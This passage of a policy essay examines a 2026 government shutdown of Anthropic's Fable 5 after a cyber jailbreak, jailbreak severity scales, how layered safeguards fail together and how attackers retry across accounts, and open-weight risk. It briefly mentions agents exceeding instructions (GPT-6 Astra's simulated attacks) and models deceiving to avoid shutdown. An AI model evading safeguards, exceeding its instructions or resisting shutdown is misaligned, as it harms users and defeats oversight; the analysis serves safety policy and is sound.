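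Resilient Cyber also calls for an independent body to run the scale and suggests OWASP, a security organisation with its own AI scoring system, which the article's author helped found. The article's other criticism is that the scale leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped using it to set deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws.

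The CJS scale isn't a settled standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system, also modelled on CVSS, that considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, so its ideas have gained support, but both systems are still proposals.

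### Was the shutdown justified?

Officials feared that hostile users, possibly including Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies, could get past Fable 5's safeguards. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. That is an exaggeration for a model that finds software flaws, but the worry was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak gave the public that ability, a later ban couldn't undo attacks that had already happened.

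More than 100 security executives, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By SpeechMap's summary, they argued that the model had done routine defensive work, such as finding a bug, writing the fix and testing it. SpeechMap adds that the flaws were in the software long before Fable 5 existed, and that defenders vastly outnumber attackers, so blocking a good repair tool leaves more flaws unfixed. This argument is weakest for new and difficult flaws, because one attacker can exploit such a flaw in thousands of systems before their owners install a fix.

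Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. This argument has theoretical support. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show that bypasses must be easy to find or dangerous, so a government can still reasonably demand that they be rare and hard to find, but not that there be none.

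The order also didn't fit the danger very well. It barred a French hospital's security team but would have left an American criminal free to use the same bypass, if Anthropic had been able to tell the two apart. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed on sale, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed in July that they were much easier to break. Those models may have been less capable of doing harm, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government took that into account.

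A pause of a few days to find out how far the bypass went would have been defensible. On the public evidence, nineteen days was too long, because Anthropic could say on the first evening that other models found the same flaws. The government may have had better evidence that it didn't publish.

### Who set the thresholds?

SpeechMap objects to how the dispute ended. It argues that Fable 5 returned with limits on what it will discuss that Anthropic and the US government had negotiated in private, with no published rule or means of review. Before June, Anthropic could loosen its filters whenever it liked, but SpeechMap says the cyber filters were in effect regulation after that.

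Public evidence supports some parts of this account better than others:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department ordered the cut-off | Anthropic's statement and a US official's confirmation |
| Its testers examined the old and new safeguards | Anthropic's announcement |
| It "approved" Fable 5 | Lutnick's public post |
| It can reimpose the controls | Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw |
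| It reviewed and approved the classifier's thresholds | SpeechMap's inference |
| It made demands about biology | No public evidence either way |

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This plausibly included the classifier's thresholds, because CAISI couldn't test the classifier without testing the effect of its settings. But officials may have approved the results without choosing any threshold themselves. Wingrove and Metz reported on June 27 that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy them.

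SpeechMap makes more cautious claims about biology. The government may have asked for nothing, been content with filters that were already very strict, or made demands that those filters already met. Users would have seen the same refusals in all three cases.

SpeechMap also predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully loosen the cyber filters even if it wanted to. That prediction now looks wrong, because Anthropic loosened them with both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The company may have cleared these changes with officials first, so they don't show that it was free to act alone.

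SpeechMap's central complaint about secrecy is sound. It wants companies to label every refusal, give a reason and publish refusal rates by topic and model version. It also wants governments to disclose what they asked for, under what authority and by what standard. If government demands were published, everyone could see which limits a company had chosen for itself.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some supporters of tougher regulation had similar complaints. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, calls the June actions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". ARI wants mandatory standards, with a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model that poses a substantial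 danger. SpeechMap worries about censorship and ARI about weak oversight, but both object to a government acting without published rules.

### An approved list for GPT-5.6

OpenAI felt the effects before Fable 5 was back. On June 26, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 only as a preview for government-approved partners, and it planned a wider release in the following weeks. SpeechMap calls GPT-5.6 the first frontier model released under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", and the company said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

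OpenAI could officially have refused this request, but it had good reason to treat it as an order because the government had switched off a competitor's best model two weeks earlier. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is a more serious kind of failure than the narrow bypass of Fable 5, yet they mention no government order against OpenAI. There may be a good explanation, such as a quick fix, but outsiders have no published standard for comparing the two cases.

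The government kept a role in decisions about access through the autumn. For example, US officials help Anthropic review applications for the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. The company has become more cautious about releases too. On November 30, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had postponed its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. This time, the company announced the delay itself before release and gave a reason, which is much easier on users than losing a model they already rely on.

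### Why a classifier gives a government leverage

The shutdown did little for robustness. It stopped all misuse of Fable 5 for 19 days, but anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could get it from another model. The new classifier closed one known gap. A more lasting benefit may be the reporting channel that Anthropic opened afterwards for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic's channel for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons is far more restrictive, and suspect that government pressure explains the difference.

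Cutting off access to the model blocked far more legitimate use than even the broadest classifier does. Anthropic says the model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and for 19 days none of them could use it, even for harmless requests.

The government could check the safeguards thoroughly, while the public had to rely on company announcements, social media posts and letters that journalists had seen. The order was also very hard to contest, because Anthropic received no written details and had to comply before it could respond. Anthropic at least had access to senior officials. A hospital or small software firm that depended on Fable 5 had no comparable way to make its case.

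The order restricted who could use the models, but a stricter classifier helped end it. Classifiers suit this kind of bargain because a company can change one quickly without altering the model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, neither the order nor the new classifier would have affected the copies people already had.

Governments have more leverage over hosted models, including those with the best safeguards, than over open-weight ones. Using that leverage abruptly gives customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

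The critics who objected to Fable 5's hidden restriction that same week put pressure on the company publicly, so anyone could see what they were asking for. A law could make official pressure similarly visible by requiring the government to publish its reasons for any such order and the test a model must pass to return. The law could also end each order after a fixed period unless a judge extends it.

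## How should safeguards be combined for different harms?

Most developers train a model to decline harmful requests, run a classifier beside it and review the logs, hoping that an attack that gets past one safeguard will fail against another. This helps less when the safeguards fail on the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a model's own training fails to stop 10% of attacks and that its classifier also misses 10%. If the errors are independent, the classifier catches nine in ten of the attacks that get past the training, and only 1% get past both. But a disguise that fools the model may well fool the classifier too. If the classifier misses half of the attacks that the training missed, 5% get through. In general,

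share that gets past both = *m* × *c*

where *m* is the share of attacks that the training misses and *c* is the share of those same attacks that the classifier also misses. Testing the classifier on a broad mix of attacks gives the 10%, not *c*. To measure *c*, the developer has to use attacks that have already beaten the model.

Shared training data makes a high *c* more likely. If a developer trains both the refusals and the classifier on the same example attacks, both may fail against a trick missing from those examples. Safeguards that rely on different evidence are less likely to fail together. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and log review can use evidence from weeks of behaviour rather than a single exchange.

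Combining safeguards also increases false positives. If the trained model and the classifier each refuse 1% of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they refuse 1.99% (1 − 0.99²). The total is lower when they tend to refuse the same requests, because a request that both would refuse counts only once.

A developer with two detectors can also require both to flag a request before the system blocks it. This cuts false positives sharply but lets through any attack that either detector misses. With the same invented error rates, the results are:

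| Rule | Overlap between the detectors' errors | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector can block | None beyond chance | 1% | 1.99% |
| Either detector can block | Half | 5% | 1.5% |
| Both must flag | None beyond chance | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both must flag | Half | 15% | 0.5% |

Anthropic's two-stage cascade required both stages to flag an exchange, which is why it needed an oversensitive first stage.

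The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, while combined tests can expose faults that appear only when safeguards interact, even if each works correctly alone.

All these percentages describe a single attempt, and an attacker can keep trying until someone stops them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

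0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

so the attacker would need about 11 accounts on average. If a new account takes only an email address, that may be an afternoon's work. If it takes a verified identity, it is a serious obstacle. A ban that comes too late to take back one answer can therefore still make the classifier much harder to beat.

### When to act before the harm and when to wait

Governments face a similar choice over dangerous activities. They can regulate an activity in advance, or let people go ahead and make them pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, identified four factors that should decide between the two:

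- Knowledge: liability works better when the people taking a risk understand it better than the authorities do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- Ability to pay: someone who can't pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to prevent it.
- The chance of a lawsuit: the same is true of someone whom the victims will probably never identify.
- Administrative cost: regulation costs something for everyone it covers, while courts are needed only when harm leads to a claim.

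A penalty can be almost useless when an attacker has limited assets and is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a hacker could gain $10,000 from an attack that does $1 million of damage. The hacker has $50,000 to lose and a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected loss is only $5,000, so the attack is still profitable. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but not for someone whose own government protects them.

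The host of a model acts like a regulator when it blocks a request, while bans, lawsuits and prosecutions serve as liability. The comparison is loose, because Shavell studied accidents and most misuse is deliberate. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both regulation and liability is generally best, since regulators know too little about the risks and liability deters too weakly. This is also a good argument for combining placements of AI safeguards.

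Irreversibility deserves separate attention. Money can replace a stolen laptop but not a life. A block is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

where *q* is the chance that a flagged request is dangerous, *H* is the lasting harm from answering a dangerous one, and *C* is the cost of blocking a harmless one. Say *C* is $20. If *H* is $1 million, a block makes sense even when only one flagged request in 50,000 is dangerous. If a correction would repair most of the damage and leave *H* at $200, more than one in 11 would have to be dangerous. In the earlier invented example, about one flagged request in 27 was harmful. That would justify blocking when $1 million is at stake, but not when $200 is.

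### Five harms

The table applies these factors to five harms. The ratings are judgements, and some depend on how good the tools become.

| Harm | Who can judge the risk? | Would the wrongdoer pay or get caught? | Cost of checking everyone first | Can anyone undo it? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Specialists working with the host | Nobody could pay; an arrest may come too late | High for some biologists and chemists, low for others | No | Runtime classifier |
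| Help with cyberattacks | The user, who knows whose system it is | Rarely; many attackers are anonymous or abroad | High, since defenders do similar work | Partly: owners can repair systems but not recall stolen data | Runtime classifier, relaxed for verified users |
| Intimate images made without consent | The person pictured | Sometimes; platforms are easier to find and fine | Low, if the rule is narrow | No | Runtime classifier |
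| Defamation or political falsehood | People who know the facts; courts | Often for a named publisher, rarely for a network of fake accounts | High for journalism, satire and criticism | Partly, through a correction | After-the-fact measure |
| An agent's own unauthorised acts | Whoever set the task | The model can't pay, but the company can | Low, if people approve only the riskiest actions | Depends on the act | Runtime checks on actions |

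Mass-casualty weapons could do so much harm that a wide safety margin makes sense, even though some biologists will lose useful answers. On a hosted model, a classifier should be the main safeguard because the host can update it when someone finds a new attack. Filtering the training data adds protection that an attacker can't get around by prompting, and it has to be the main safeguard on an open-weight model. Log review can also help, since the attacker still has laboratory work to do, which leaves time to intervene. DNA manufacturers' checks on orders can catch someone the AI company missed.

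Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate cyber work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" An identity check can answer part of that question, so trusted access is more valuable for preventing cyberattacks than a better detector. For unverified users, the classifier should concentrate on tasks that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic uses this test for its prohibited category, and accepts that defenders regularly do some of the work it blocks, such as evading antivirus software. The model should be trained to explain and repair the programmer's flaw, while reviewers check logs for campaigns made up of routine requests.

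In some attacks, neither the model nor the classifier has anything to detect. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder, while the harmful part is in the web page or attachment, which the model never processes. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary business emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences. Anthropic draws a similar boundary. Its cyber classifiers cover phishing that delivers malicious software but not other fraud and scams, some of which separate classifiers block.

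Intimate images raise the same problem of missing context, since a model can't tell whether the person in a photograph agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated these images as an exception to their argument, but changed their minds after a reader pointed this out. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is a reasonable trade-off, because false positives do much less harm than they do with email. A host could get most of the benefit from a narrower rule that blocks sexualised edits of uploaded photographs of people but allows images of invented adults. This would mainly affect adults who want such pictures of themselves, a small loss compared with the harm to victims. Takedowns are still necessary for images from open models, but most of the people who will see an image have often seen it before a 48-hour deadline passes.

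Safeguards against sexual images of children don't have to assess consent. Developers should train the model to refuse requests for them, and the classifier should block them whatever the user says.

The case for acting after the fact is clearest for falsehoods. If a user asks for an article accusing a mayor of taking bribes, nothing in the request shows whether the accusation is true. Later, a court can hear witnesses and a newspaper can print a correction. Blocking all such accusations would protect corrupt mayors as well as honest ones, and it wouldn't stop much propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. An attacker could have a model summarise real news accurately, then add the misleading context themselves.

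Training is still needed because a chatbot may invent an accusation that nobody asked for. The developer is then easy to identify and can usually pay damages, so liability gives it a good reason to make the model more accurate. Relying on action after the fact is hardest to justify just before an election, when a correction may arrive after the vote. Platforms can respond by quickly labelling or removing networks of fake accounts, without deciding whether every post is true.

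An agent that exceeds its instructions has no money to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built or used it. That company can also confine the agent to the systems it needs and require a person's approval before the agent publishes software, sends a message to a stranger or deletes data. Most steps would need no approval, which limits the extra work. Clearer instructions made GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks much rarer but didn't end them, so a company shouldn't rely on instructions and training alone. It should also review logs for anything the checks missed, preferably with a different model from the one that acted, because two copies of the same model may miss the same problems.

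### Is safety a property of the model?

Safety engineers usually assess a machine in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with upstream safety, which concerns what a general-purpose model might do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb.

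Narayanan and Kapoor think developers rely far too much on safeguards in the model. They argue that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside it, at the points where attackers use its output. They also argue that finding misuse in the logs is much easier than preventing it in the model, partly because a reviewer can treat an attack that has already happened as evidence of the user's intent.

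This argument is convincing for phishing and propaganda but weaker for weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of giving no help. Fable 5's broad biology blocks at launch partly confirmed this, but Anthropic later reduced them, which suggests that a classifier can separate a biology lesson from more dangerous work. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, it is no longer adequate to compare the model's help with what is already online.

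Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) objects that some safety measures make sense at the model level, others belong in the wider system, and blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their essay calls aligning models useful and lists exceptions to its argument, including sexual images of children. The remaining disagreement is about how many exceptions there are, and more capable models have probably added to the list.

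Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for a broad portfolio of defences, with more emphasis on what happens outside AI companies. Aligning models is only one part of that portfolio. They want societal resilience, the most neglected part today, to become central. For cyberattacks, that could mean hospitals that install security updates quickly and can keep treating patients when their computers fail. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can depend on keeping them from attackers.

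Kapoor and colleagues hold that people and organisations adapt more slowly than AI improves. This creates a difficulty for their own position, because a criminal with a new model may adapt faster than an organisation such as a hospital with an old computer system. Slow adaptation is a good reason to start early, but also to keep strong safeguards on the best hosted models in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. A classifier that delays attackers for six months is much more useful if defenders spend those months fixing their systems.

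### Anthropic's several layers

Anthropic combines several safeguards so that no single failure is decisive, an approach called defence in depth. It lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. Anthropic also says in its constitution for Claude that the model isn't the only safeguard against misuse. This gives Claude a reason to help in doubtful cases, such as that of the programmer with the flaw, where a model acting as the last defence would refuse.

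Each layer can become weaker because the others exist. If the model answers more ambiguous requests because there is a classifier, and the classifier's designers raise its threshold for blocking because the model is well trained, an ambiguous attack may get past both. Multiplying their separate failure rates then underestimates the chance that both fail, because the failures have a common cause. The same company also sets up all the layers, so one mistaken view of a threat can weaken them all.

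Anthropic could answer this by testing the model with the classifiers off, then the classifiers on the attacks that succeed, and then the complete system. Publishing all three results would let outsiders see how much the layers add to each other. Defence in depth is still better than relying on one safeguard, but the number of layers is a poor measure of how well it works.

### Microsoft's rule of human control

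Microsoft's draft code for its own models puts human control ahead of autonomy and all-purpose superintelligence. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, neither users nor companies that build on the models could override its red lines. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, produce malicious deepfakes, expand their own goals, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Any other AI system they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment in September 2026 and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

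This order of priorities is sensible for agents, because an agent that stops when told to can be wrong about many other things without doing lasting damage. But a written rule against evading oversight doesn't make a model obey it, so the off switch has to work without the model's cooperation. Microsoft's wider policies cover some of this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks loss of control as a high-risk capability, including a model's ability to use deception to avoid shutdown. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes layered safeguards for the company's image models and separates the duties of developers from those of companies that deploy their systems.

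Microsoft's red line on cyberattacks is less persuasive. According to Gibson's summary, it rules out exploit code and intrusion procedures, which authorised penetration testers need. A flat rule is easier to test and harder to talk a model out of, but this one would lead testers to use other companies' models, including open ones with no monitoring. Microsoft could keep the public rule simple and offer verified testers a separate model.

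### Controls on harmful acts instead of models

Defenders of open-weight models would rather control what people do with a model than who can have one. If the best defences are email scanners, software updates and the police, publishing the weights may add little danger. Narayanan and Kapoor propose judging each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. In 2024, they reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in making intimate images without consent. They also note that security researchers generally prefer a world where everyone has attack tools to one where only attackers do. In July 2026, an open model helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in after its usual model had refused, which supports this view.

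The trouble with relying on downstream defences is that hospitals, schools and victims pay for them, while the developer that publishes the weights gets the credit and some of the business. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and that no law makes developers bear their share. Some harms may also have no downstream defence that works in time, since a spam filter can stop a million phishing emails but nothing comparable stops a pathogen once it is spreading.

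Their partial remedy is to require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover companies that sell access to open models online, but not people who run models privately, including attackers, so the decision to publish a model still has to depend on the harm. The 2024 result on flaw-finding needs repeating before anyone uses it to defend a new release, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, solved most of Moonshot's exploit-writing tasks.
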